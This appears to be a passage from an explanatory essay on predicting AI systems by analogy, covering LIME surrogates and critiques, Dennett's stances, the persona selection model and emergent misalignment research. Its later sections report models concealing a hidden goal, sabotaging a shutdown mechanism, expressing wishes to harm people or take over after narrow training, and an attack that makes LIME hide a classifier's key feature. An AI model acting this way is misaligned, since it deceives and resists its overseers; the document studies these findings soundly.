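Hesse thought the strength of an inference depended partly on how much the source and target share compared with how much they differ, and also on whether those features are causally connected to the one being inferred. If both banks bought their scoring software from the same company, Ana has some reason to expect the student exemption at her own bank. But if the second bank has the exemption because a university founded it to serve students, she should not expect it elsewhere, however much else the banks have in common.

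Hesse gave no formula for weighing the shared features against the differences, and *The Material Theory of Induction* argues that no formula will cover every case. It holds that an analogical inference is good when some fact about the case supports it, such as the banks' common supplier, and that people have to discover such facts by investigation. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound and water waves travel through a medium, so they inferred that light waves do too. The analogy looked strong at the time, and they could not have told from its form that it would fail.

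### A source made to order

Ana had to find a bank that resembled hers, but a surrogate model is a source that someone builds to resemble the system. Fitting the surrogate to the system's outputs creates the positive analogy, which is their agreement on most of the inputs the builder tried. The negative analogy consists of the remaining disagreements and usually differences in their internal workings, because a surrogate has to be simpler than the system to be useful. The system's outputs on untried inputs are neutral. Predictions about them rely on the statistical fact that the new inputs are like the ones the builder used.

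People tend to conclude from a surrogate that the system will give the same output as the surrogate for a new input, and that it will do so for the same reasons. Agreement between their outputs is direct evidence only for the first conclusion.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), an influential method of building surrogates. The method is "local" because each surrogate concerns a single decision, and "model-agnostic" because it works on any system the analyst can run, with no need to look inside.

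To explain Ana's refusal, an analyst would make many copies of her application, varying her income, number of late payments and years as a customer. The analyst would run the lender's system on each copy, record the score, and give more weight to copies that more closely resemble the real application. The analyst would then fit a simple model to the scores, counting errors on the heavily weighted copies most. That model might be "income minus 10 per late payment". Ribeiro and colleagues worked mainly with texts and pictures, which they altered by deleting words or greying out patches.

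LIME chooses the simple model by solving this problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The "argmin" is the model g that makes the quantity in brackets as small as possible, which is the surrogate's error near x plus a penalty for complexity.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| x | The input whose output needs explaining | Income 45 thousand, one late payment, two years |
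| f | The system | The lender's system, with f(x) = 35 |
| z | An altered copy of x | Income 47 thousand, one late payment, two years |
| z′ | The same copy in terms a person can read, such as a list of the words present | Identical to z, since the form is already readable |
| G | The family of simple models allowed | Weighted sums of the three inputs |
| g | One model from that family | Income minus 10 per late payment |
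| πₓ(z) | The weight of copy z, which shrinks with its distance from x | Near 1 for almost identical applications |
| L(f, g, πₓ) | The error of g as an imitation of f near x | Zero if g matches every copy with any weight |
| Ω(g) | The penalty for complexity | Zero for up to two inputs, infinite for more |
| ξ(x) | The winning model, which serves as the explanation | Income minus 10 per late payment |

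The error is a weighted sum of squared differences over all the copies, L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))². The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

The choice of σ can change the explanation. For example, one copy of Ana's application says she has been a customer for six years. The system scores it 45, because the late payment no longer counts, while "income minus 10 per late payment" scores it 35. The squared difference is 100. If the distance is twice σ, the weight is about 0.018 and the copy adds only 1.8 to the error, so it has little effect on which surrogate fits best. If the analyst doubles σ, the weight rises to about 0.37 and the same copy adds 37. With enough copies like this, the best-fitting model would subtract fewer than 10 points for a late payment, which would be wrong for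 both Ana, who lost 10 points, and a six-year customer, who would lose none.

The copies also vary by chance. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) similarly warns that explanation methods in general may give different results even for the same data and model. If Ana asked twice and got different reasons for the same score, at least one of the answers would be a poor guide to it.

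LIME can still be useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the held-out test messages. For one message, LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as important words, although they have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had apparently learned a quirk of this collection of messages and would probably do badly on others. Once the surrogate had identified these words, the researchers could confirm the problem by counting them, without relying on the surrogate any further.

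They also described two cases that LIME cannot handle. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of important patches won't reveal the reason, because the tint covers the whole image. If a system's behaviour is highly non-linear even among close neighbours, no weighted sum will fit it well. The analyst can measure how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and report the result with the explanation.

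### What 90% agreement can hide

Suppose the lender's telephone staff start using Ana's surrogate, with the lender's threshold of 40, to predict the decision for everyone who calls. The surrogate is always right about newer customers, but it leaves out the five-year exemption, so it can be wrong about long-standing ones. If 80% of applicants are newer customers and the surrogate is wrong about half of the remaining 20%, its overall agreement with the system is 80% + 10% = 90%, even though its predictions for long-standing customers are no better than chance.

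The surrogate gets 100 out of 1,000 applicants wrong. The exemption can only raise a score, so every mistake is a predicted refusal for someone the system would approve. If the staff predict 400 refusals, a quarter of them are wrong, but all the approvals they predict are right. A caller who gives up after hearing a wrong prediction loses a loan the system would have granted, and because she never applies, the lender's records won't show the mistake.

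The score can also change with the mix of applicants, even if the surrogate and the system stay the same. If half of the applicants were long-standing customers, and each group's error rate stayed the same, agreement would fall to 75%. A high score may also mean very little. For a lender that turns down nine applicants in ten, a surrogate that always predicted refusal would reach 90%.

Agreement of 90% with the black box is good by the standards of published methods. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests in which the best method approached 85% and LIME often did worse. Rudin argues that if a surrogate is right 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust them or the black box. That goes too far when people know where the errors are. All 100 of the mistakes made by the lender's surrogate concern customers of more than five years, so someone who has been a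 customer for two years can rely on it completely. She can't learn this from the overall score, and breaking the score down by group only helps if someone thinks of the right groups. A better first step is to list the disagreements and read through them, since anyone who did so would soon notice the pattern.

### The charge of rationalisation

Even a surrogate that always agrees with the system might compute its outputs differently. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model, with race as one of its inputs, to COMPAS and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with those two factors. A surrogate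 that includes race could imitate such a system well, but the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would misstate what the system computes. COMPAS might treat people unfairly in either case, but a court that wanted to correct it would need to know which inputs were responsible.

Rudin argues that an explanation must represent the process that produced the output. A surrogate produces its outputs by a different process, so it can only rationalise the system's decision, not explain it. The reason it supplies fits the decision but may not be the actual one. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

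Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the objection in a weaker form that he thinks is easier to defend:

1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the system.
2. A surrogate represents the system imperfectly, so their outputs sometimes differ.
3. A model with both of these shortcomings probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
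4. Therefore surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because many scientific models misrepresent their subject and still help people understand it.

### Useful falsehoods

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. It treats the molecules as if they did not interact, though in every real gas they do. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood like this an idealisation. Fleisher also describes a model of why vampire bats share food with bats that have failed to feed. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove the effects of chance and sexual reproduction, which makes it easier to see how bats that return favours do better in the long run.

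If premise 3 held for models in general, neither of these could teach anyone much about gases or bats. Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods are useful in the same ways. They make the model simple enough to follow, mark what does not matter by setting its influence to zero, and focus attention on one pattern among many, here the effect of small changes to a single application. An applicant often wants to know about small changes, since she may be able to earn slightly more but not to transform her finances.

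The comparison is persuasive for simplicity and focus, but less so for flagging. A zero works as a flag if the reader knows it is false, as a physicist knows that molecules interact. Ana lacks that kind of background, so if her explanation gives "years as a customer" an importance of zero, she will conclude that the years never count. The surrogate shows only that they made no difference among applications very close to hers. An engineer who knows how LIME works would read the zero correctly.

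Physicists also know roughly when the gas law fails, for instance at high pressure, while people who use a surrogate often have no comparable list of exceptions. Fleisher concedes that different methods often identify different features as important, that some fail when someone tries to fool them, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He claims only that nothing about surrogates prevents them in principle from giving understanding. He establishes this, but the lender's staff cannot use it to decide whether to believe their own surrogate.

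### Sullivan's test

Sullivan makes the same comparison with science but adds a case in which idealisation went wrong. A Dutch government institute modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres but that nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model overestimated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed the assumption. The problem with the nitrogen model cannot be falsehood alone, because the gas law is also false.

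Her framework separates successful idealisations from deceptive explanations by asking about four things:

- the purpose of the explanation, such as understanding a decision or learning how to reverse it;
- the kind of idealisation involved, and what justifies using it for that purpose;
- the standards for that kind of idealisation, and whether the model passes a test based on them;
- the explanation that people finally receive, and whether they understand its purpose and limits.

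An explanation can fail on any of these points, or because they do not fit together. A surrogate that passes every technical test may still mislead Ana if the letter describes it badly, even if nobody intends to mislead her. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces deceptive explanations to technical limits, cognitive biases and organisational priorities as well as to malice.

For the third point, Sullivan assumes that methods like LIME aim at what the philosopher Michael Strevens calls minimalist idealisation, which permits distortion only of things that make no difference to the result. The gas law meets this condition at low pressure, because physicists can put the interactions between molecules back into the equation term by term and the extra terms contribute almost nothing. The lender can likewise put its exemption back into the surrogate. This changes no decision for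 customers of up to five years, but it turns a refusal into an approval for many long-standing customers with late payments. The surrogate is therefore a successful idealisation for the first group but a serious distortion for the second.

Sullivan offers three rules that could turn this standard into a test. In her notation, b is the black box and e is the surrogate.

*Map* requires b(x) = e(x) for every input x. The lender's surrogate fails this test because it gives a different answer from the lender's model for 100 of the 1,000 applicants. Even a surrogate that passed could use different features from the model it imitates, which was Rudin's point about COMPAS.

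*Elimination* requires that removing any of the features the surrogate treats as irrelevant leaves the system's decision unchanged. Formally, b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of features and Y is any subset of the supposedly irrelevant ones. For Ana, the surrogate treats only her years as a customer as irrelevant. Without them her score is still 35 and the system still refuses her, so the surrogate passes. It fails for a six-year customer with otherwise identical figures, because the system approves that customer only when it counts the years.

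*Prob* relaxes either rule by requiring only that it hold with a probability above a threshold t. With t at 0.8, the lender's surrogate passes the relaxed version of *map*. Sullivan doubts that even 0.8 is high enough if the aim is to find causes, though she thinks a probabilistic rule could suit engineers looking for faults. A probabilistic rule also has the same problem as agreement scores, since a surrogate can pass the threshold while doing badly on one group.

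Elimination seems the best of the three for explaining a single decision, but it only tests the effect of removing a feature, not of changing its value. Ana would still be refused if her two years were removed, but the system would approve her if they became six. A surrogate can therefore pass elimination in Ana's case without showing her that waiting would get her the loan.

This is one reason Sullivan begins with purpose. She separates explanations that help people understand a decision from "recourse", or advice on how to reverse one. Recourse may legitimately leave out the main reason for a refusal, such as one the person cannot change, as long as the person knows they are getting advice. It depends on facts about the world as well as the model. A surrogate might correctly show that a higher income would help Ana, but the advice could backfire if she could earn more only by changing jobs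 and the lender considered how long applicants had been with their employer.

Sullivan finds widespread failure among the leading methods, including counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change to the input would have reversed the decision. Her verdict depends on the assumption that these methods aim at minimalist idealisation. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination, so she relies partly on indirect evidence that the methods are fragile. For example, Dylan Slack and colleagues made LIME hide the feature that mattered most to a classifier. They did the same to SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features.

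As a remedy, Sullivan suggests using several imperfect models together, as chemists do with two incompatible models of the chemical bond. Slack's attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, so an auditor who used both would be harder to fool. But there is no settled rule for combining explanations that conflict, and seeing several at once can confuse people. Sullivan thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

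Fleisher and Sullivan together show that a surrogate does not fail to explain a system merely because it computes differently. Each surrogate must still be tested for the purpose and the people it serves. Nor do they answer Rudin's practical argument that a simple model could often replace the black box. She reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Where that is so, a court does not need a surrogate. Fleisher replies that many developers believe black boxes are considerably more accurate for some tasks, such as image recognition and translation. The two positions are compatible because they concern different tasks, and Rudin's argument clearly applies to a lender with three inputs.

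### Testing the reasons

More recent work examines how to test what a surrogate implies about a system's reasons. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that explanation methods can contribute to scientific understanding if researchers make their outputs testable, like any other scientific explanation. They illustrate the value of explanation with the history of scurvy. The British navy gave sailors a daily ration of lemons from 1797, and the remedy worked, but for more than a century it also failed in ways that nobody could explain. Some suppliers had boiled the juice or stored it in copper, and others had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Scientists could explain these failures only after they identified vitamin C. "Lemons prevent scurvy" was a good summary of past cases, as a surrogate is, but it didn't include the conditions on which it depended.

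The lender's surrogate implies that one late payment lowers any applicant's score by 10 points. An analyst can refute this in seconds, without access to the rule, by running an erasure test on a six-year customer, but the analyst has to think of testing a long-standing customer.

Some widely used checks are less informative. *Feature salience* (2026) examined methods that assign importance to parts of an image and found that their results depended mainly on structural properties of the image unrelated to what the models had learned about the task. The paper notes that researchers often score such methods by a form of erasure. It also cites Stefan Haufe and colleagues, who argue that the methods fail because their designers never precisely defined the problem an explanation should solve. Sullivan addresses the same gap by demanding a stated purpose.

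*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) objects to judging explanations only by how faithfully they describe a model's internal causes, because users may find a faithful account opaque or arbitrary. It also warns against appealing stories that are only weakly connected to what the model did. The lender's staff could avoid both problems by adding "for customers of up to five years" to their rule of thumb. The rule would still be short enough to use on the telephone, and it would be right about everyone it covers. Staff would have to look up customers of more than five years in the system itself.

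## Predicting a system from its likeness to people, characters and other AI systems

People often predict what an AI system will do by comparing it to something they already know, such as human beings, fictional characters or older AI systems. Ana could picture a cautious loan officer without any help, whereas someone had to build the surrogate that the lender's telephone staff use. People rely on these comparisons most with language models, which can respond to any text, because no rule of thumb as short as "income minus 10 per late payment" covers what such a model does.

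### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three "stances", or strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, explains them with Dennett's favourite example, a chess computer. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and what the computer is made of to predict its behaviour, by calculating the flow of electrons after each key press. From the design stance, one ignores the material and predicts from how the parts are meant to function, by following millions of lines of code. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position, ranks the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst, and expects it to play one of the top four.

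The intentional stance lets someone predict a chess program's moves without knowing its mechanism, because they only have to work out which moves are good, and that depends on chess rather than on the computer. Two programs with different code get the same forecast if both play well. But if one has a fault that makes it lose its queen needlessly in certain positions, reasoning about good play won't reveal the fault. Someone would have to read the code or study the program's past games.

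This is prediction by analogy, with an idealised person as the source. Zerilli says he uses "belief" and "desire" analogically, for whatever plays the same role in a machine's behaviour as beliefs and desires play in a person's, without claiming that machines literally have them. If Ana treats the lender's system as wanting its money back and believing that late payers are risky, she will mispredict its decisions about long-standing customers, as she would by comparing it to the cautious loan officer. She could add the belief that late payments stop mattering after five years, but she would have to learn that from the rule or from past decisions, because her general knowledge of lenders wouldn't suggest it.

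### Whether beliefs and desires are enough to judge a decision

Zerilli argues that belief-and-desire explanations often give people all they need to judge whether an automated decision was justified. He requires the explanation to track the system's behaviour well enough that people can use it to predict outputs much better than chance, even for new inputs.

Zerilli's first reason is parity, since he thinks a machine that takes over a human role should normally face the same standard as a person. When a judge says she gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful, nobody demands a scan of her brain, though brains are at least as hard to follow as neural networks. He also values brevity. A council that bans tall buildings can state the two or three considerations that moved most of its members, and detailed images of their brains during the vote would only obscure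 that information. Finally, he treats prediction as a check on explanation. If the stated factors really produced a decision, we should be able to predict from them that replaying events would lead to the same outcome.

Zerilli applies this to a neural network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to predict whether they will reoffend. Its "beliefs" are those facts plus whatever generalisations it picked up in training. One generalisation, put very crudely, might be that anyone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale is high risk. Its "desire" is just to assign risk scores, which Zerilli admits is rather trivial. If an explanation revealed that the network associated Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner could challenge the score in court without knowing anything about the weights.

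The main objection, which Rudin raised against surrogates, is that an explanation can match a system's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Zerilli replies that an explanation may be highly idealised as long as it tracks the system's behaviour. His example, which resembles Rudin's account of COMPAS, is a model that uses age and criminal history but not race. He says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. This is hard to reconcile with his view that we know why a decision was made only if the factors we cite were operative. Race was not operative in this example, and accurate predictions would not reveal that. His argument works better for deciding whether to challenge a decision than for working out what to correct.

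Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, for instance when they have to repair a malfunction or when a system relies on a correlation that nobody can interpret. He also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. That is reasonable for a network that scores prisoners, but not for language models. Lindsey's team found a hidden goal in a model that had learned to conceal it, and anyone who relied on the model's stated aims would have predicted it badly.

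### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest predicting an AI assistant based on a language model as one would predict a character in a story. This analogy is more specific than comparing the assistant to a rational agent. The researchers work at Anthropic and credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

Their first premise concerns pre-training, in which a model learns to predict how documents continue. In one of their examples, a story's main character, Linda, asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The training documents contain vast numbers of real and invented people, so the model learns to reproduce the behaviour of many characters, called personas, in its text.

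In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its weights to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. The second premise, according to Marks and colleagues, is that this training mainly selects and refines one persona from those the model can already produce.

If both premises are right, people who use an AI assistant are dealing mostly with this character, and they can predict the assistant by reasoning about the character's traits. Marks and colleagues distinguish the character, which they call the Assistant, from the language model that generates its text. They think attributing goals to the model may be a mistake, but attributing them to the Assistant is as sensible as attributing them to David. For example, if the Assistant prefers not to answer harmful requests, people can expect it to object to retraining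 that would make it answer them.

The same reasoning applies to the effects of training. If developers train a model to give a certain reply to a certain input, the forecaster asks what sort of character would reply that way, and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. In its strictest form, this method treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being an honest programmer and 1% to it being a saboteur. Suppose also that an honest programmer writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and a saboteur 50% of the time. After one example of unrequested insecure code, the weights are 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the honest programmer and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the saboteur, so the saboteur's probability rises to about 34%. A second example raises it to about 96%. But if the user had asked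 for insecure code and both characters were equally likely to write it, the probability would stay at 1%.

The numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict form somewhat too strong. But the last case corresponds to a real technique, inoculation prompting. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general, but not if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code.

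### How good the evidence for the character is

Several other training results fit the persona selection model. After researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States had 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Researchers trained another model on documents about an assistant called Pangolin that responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had been given no examples of Pangolin doing so.

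Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Its post-training probably didn't encourage that answer. The paperclip answer is better evidence than the blazer that a model is portraying a character, because it specifically fits an AI with a secret. A system that only repeated common human phrases might also mention its clothes.

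There is also evidence from inside the networks. In versions of GPT-4o that had learned to misbehave, researchers at OpenAI found a feature that was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening or weakening this feature made the misbehaviour more or less common. Other researchers found an internal direction that marks how assistant-like a model's current persona is. This direction already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret, in which case research would overstate how much models inherit.

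Some mistakes do not look human. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 before reversing itself in the next sentence. Marks and colleagues compare this to an author who writes a character badly, for instance by having a scientist give the wrong boiling point because the author doesn't know the right one. This explanation may well be true, but it makes the analogy less useful for prediction. Someone who reasons from the character will not expect the error, and can explain any failure afterwards as the author's mistake.

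Marks and colleagues leave open how exhaustive their account is. Someone who fully understood the Assistant might still be surprised by the system. They describe a range of views. At one end, the language model runs the character neutrally, as an operating system runs a program. At the other, it is an alien agent with its own goals that uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, it might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to present.

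Their example of the middle view involves two personas, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. If developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn either to present an Alice who lies or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads people even though neither persona is dishonest. A forecaster who had established that Alice was truthful would wrongly predict that the system would not mislead people about the Olympics.

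### Where the human analogy misleads

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that research on language models relies too heavily on comparisons with people. They looked for abstracts with at least one sentence in which "he" or "she" would fit the AI system better than "it". The share of such abstracts among computer science papers that mention large language models rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that wording is only a rough sign of how researchers think, so they also examine the assumptions behind it.

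One of those assumptions is that human-like behaviour comes from human-like intentions. If a model makes a false statement in an experiment, researchers may conclude that it meant to deceive, and then that it has a deceptive character. Ibrahim and Cheng think the behaviour may be specific to the situation, and that it is often better to treat it as role-play. Marks and colleagues would agree about the role-play, but they differ over how far a role extends, because their forecasts depend on the Assistant having fairly stable traits across conversations.

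Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. Later work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after someone clarifies the instructions. A model acting to preserve itself should keep resisting, while a model that misread its priorities should mostly stop.

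Ibrahim and Cheng also describe an alternative, which is to predict a system's behavior from the problem it was trained to solve. Language models learn by predicting text, so they should do better on tasks and wordings that are common in their training data, even when a rarer version is no harder for a person. Researchers have found such effects, including in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. This approach could have predicted some of the odd errors that have to be treated as exceptions under the character analogy. But Ibrahim and Cheng do not want to abandon human comparisons, and they accept that some may be unavoidable for systems trained on human writing.

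### What people infer from a right answer

Ordinary users also apply what they know about people to models. If a colleague can do college physics, we assume they can do school arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such generalisations about language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

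For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, but a small language model called BERT, trained on the judgements, could predict which pairs would change it. Given one pair that did and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change people's estimates more often than right ones.

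Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with what eight models could actually do. They scored each expectation as follows:

ℓ = y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and b is the person's estimate of the chance that it will answer correctly. α sets how much it matters to be sceptical about wrong answers. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so the threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

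| Threshold | Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that strong models can create false confidence. In their example, two models do arithmetic perfectly, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. If a user gives the first model 100 arithmetic questions, it gets them all right. If the second model's skill in multivariable calculus leads the user to give it 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets 200 of the 300 right. The more capable model has the worse record because the user expected it to be good at the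 same things as a person.

The reversal in the table is small, though. GPT-4 trails Alpaca by only 0.013 at the strictest threshold, an estimate based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The table also uses BERT's predictions of what people would expect from an unnamed model, and users who knew they were dealing with GPT-4 might have expected something different. The models are now several generations old, and Vafa and colleagues expected generalisations to change as people learned more about what models can do. The individual failures are more instructive than the averages. Llama-2, for example, tracked players' positions in one football puzzle but failed an almost identical one, which few people would expect of anyone who had solved the first.

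### Emergent misalignment as a test

A better test of an analogy is whether it predicts something nobody has yet seen. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers from models trained this way have expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on these three types of data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts on other subjects.

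Owain Evans, one of the discoverers, said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded that summer (Qureshi, 2026) that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the result. His team had also asked people in a small survey what they thought would happen, without revealing the result, and they did not expect it. He did not say how expert the respondents were, but he thought most researchers had been surprised too.

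The persona selection model now explains the effect easily, since a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's code is probably not a good person. The idea behind it had been in print since at least 2022, yet the effect came as a surprise, perhaps partly because the analogy allows several forecasts. Suppose we add a third character to the earlier calculation, a careless programmer with a starting share of 10% who writes insecure code as often as the saboteur does. Each example fits both equally well, so the careless programmer stays ten times as likely as the saboteur however many examples there are. The forecast would then be a sloppy assistant rather than a malicious one. Nobody could tell which character to choose until after the experiment.

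Marks and colleagues do make some claims that could turn out to be false. Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. They could train it to say that it doesn't know the instructions, or that it can't reveal them. The persona selection model predicts that training the assistant to claim ignorance will make it more willing to lie about other things. An experimenter could write down this prediction beforehand and check it, which would be a much fairer test of the model than explaining emergent misalignment in retrospect.

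Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to forecast the misbehaviour without appealing to a character. Before the harmful training, they recorded each model's activations for the training examples and for 822 test prompts, then measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training examples. After training, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew and 0 would mean no relationship. For models without the harmful training, it was about −0.07.

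The forecast only covers which prompts will go wrong, not whether the training will have a broad effect in the first place, which was the surprising part. The researchers also averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlations, which usually makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts.

Li and colleagues use the same measure to argue against the idea that the models acquire an evil persona. They compared models trained on insecure code with models that they had instead instructed to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers.

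| Correlation between distance and harmfulness | Qwen3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Olmo-3.1 | Gemma-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Instructed to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Shown eight evil answers | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

On average, only the trained models misbehaved more on prompts close to the training data. But results for the instructed models varied a lot, and Olmo behaved almost the same way when instructed as when trained. The comparison is evidence against a persona that is equally evil everywhere, but it doesn't rule out one that appears mainly in situations like those in which the model learned it.

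Other findings are harder to reconcile with any human analogy. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing the content cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. Adding a random fragment of text to the end of a question could also drastically change how harmful the answers were, whereas such a fragment would not make a malicious person harmless. The distance measure did not reliably predict these changes either, although a more elaborate measure based on the same activations did moderately well.

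It is also unclear what a forecast should predict. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different automated judges and scoring rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they trained a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, nearly 6% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but that this apparent improvement was largely due to a difference in response length. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways, so someone might forecast the rate correctly without knowing how either model would behave.

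### From one model to the next

The obvious source for predicting a new model is its predecessor, since the two usually have much more in common with each other than either has with a person. But the shared features have to be relevant to the behaviour in question, as Hesse required. If the lender dropped its five-year exemption, last year's decisions would still be a perfect guide to how it treats people who have been customers for two years, but a bad guide for many who have been customers for six.

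Even when two AI systems are closely related, a remedy for one may not work on the other. Li and colleagues took two copies of Olmo, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code, and extracted from each an internal direction associated with its misbehaviour. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction from the other copy instead raised the rate to 15.3%, more than three times the original.

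Marks and colleagues report a case in which a model behaved unlike the pre-trained version from which Anthropic had made it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers two tasks, one that the model tends to prefer and a harmful one that it tends to avoid, and tosses a coin to choose between them. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. In one version of the message, the model chose the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The effect appeared across many variants, while the pre-trained version usually gave each side about an even chance.

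A tester might well have missed this. Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly continue text just as pre-trained ones do. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. A tester who compared the two versions on ordinary documents would have found them very similar and had good reason to expect a fair coin.

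Predicting a larger model's behavior from a smaller one's carries a similar risk. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a finding that emergent misalignment increases with model size. A developer who tested training data on a small model and saw little harm could therefore underestimate what the same data would do to a large one.

The analogy between successive assistants has some causal support, because developers train later assistants on documents that include text by and about earlier ones. A new model may therefore learn what an AI assistant is like partly from its predecessors. Marks and colleagues think this could keep future assistants similar to present ones, but that much heavier post-training could make them less like any character in the documents. They had not noticed their account of assistants becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training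 grew substantially, though they describe this as an intuition and give no measurements.

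## When it is reasonable to accept an explanation one cannot check

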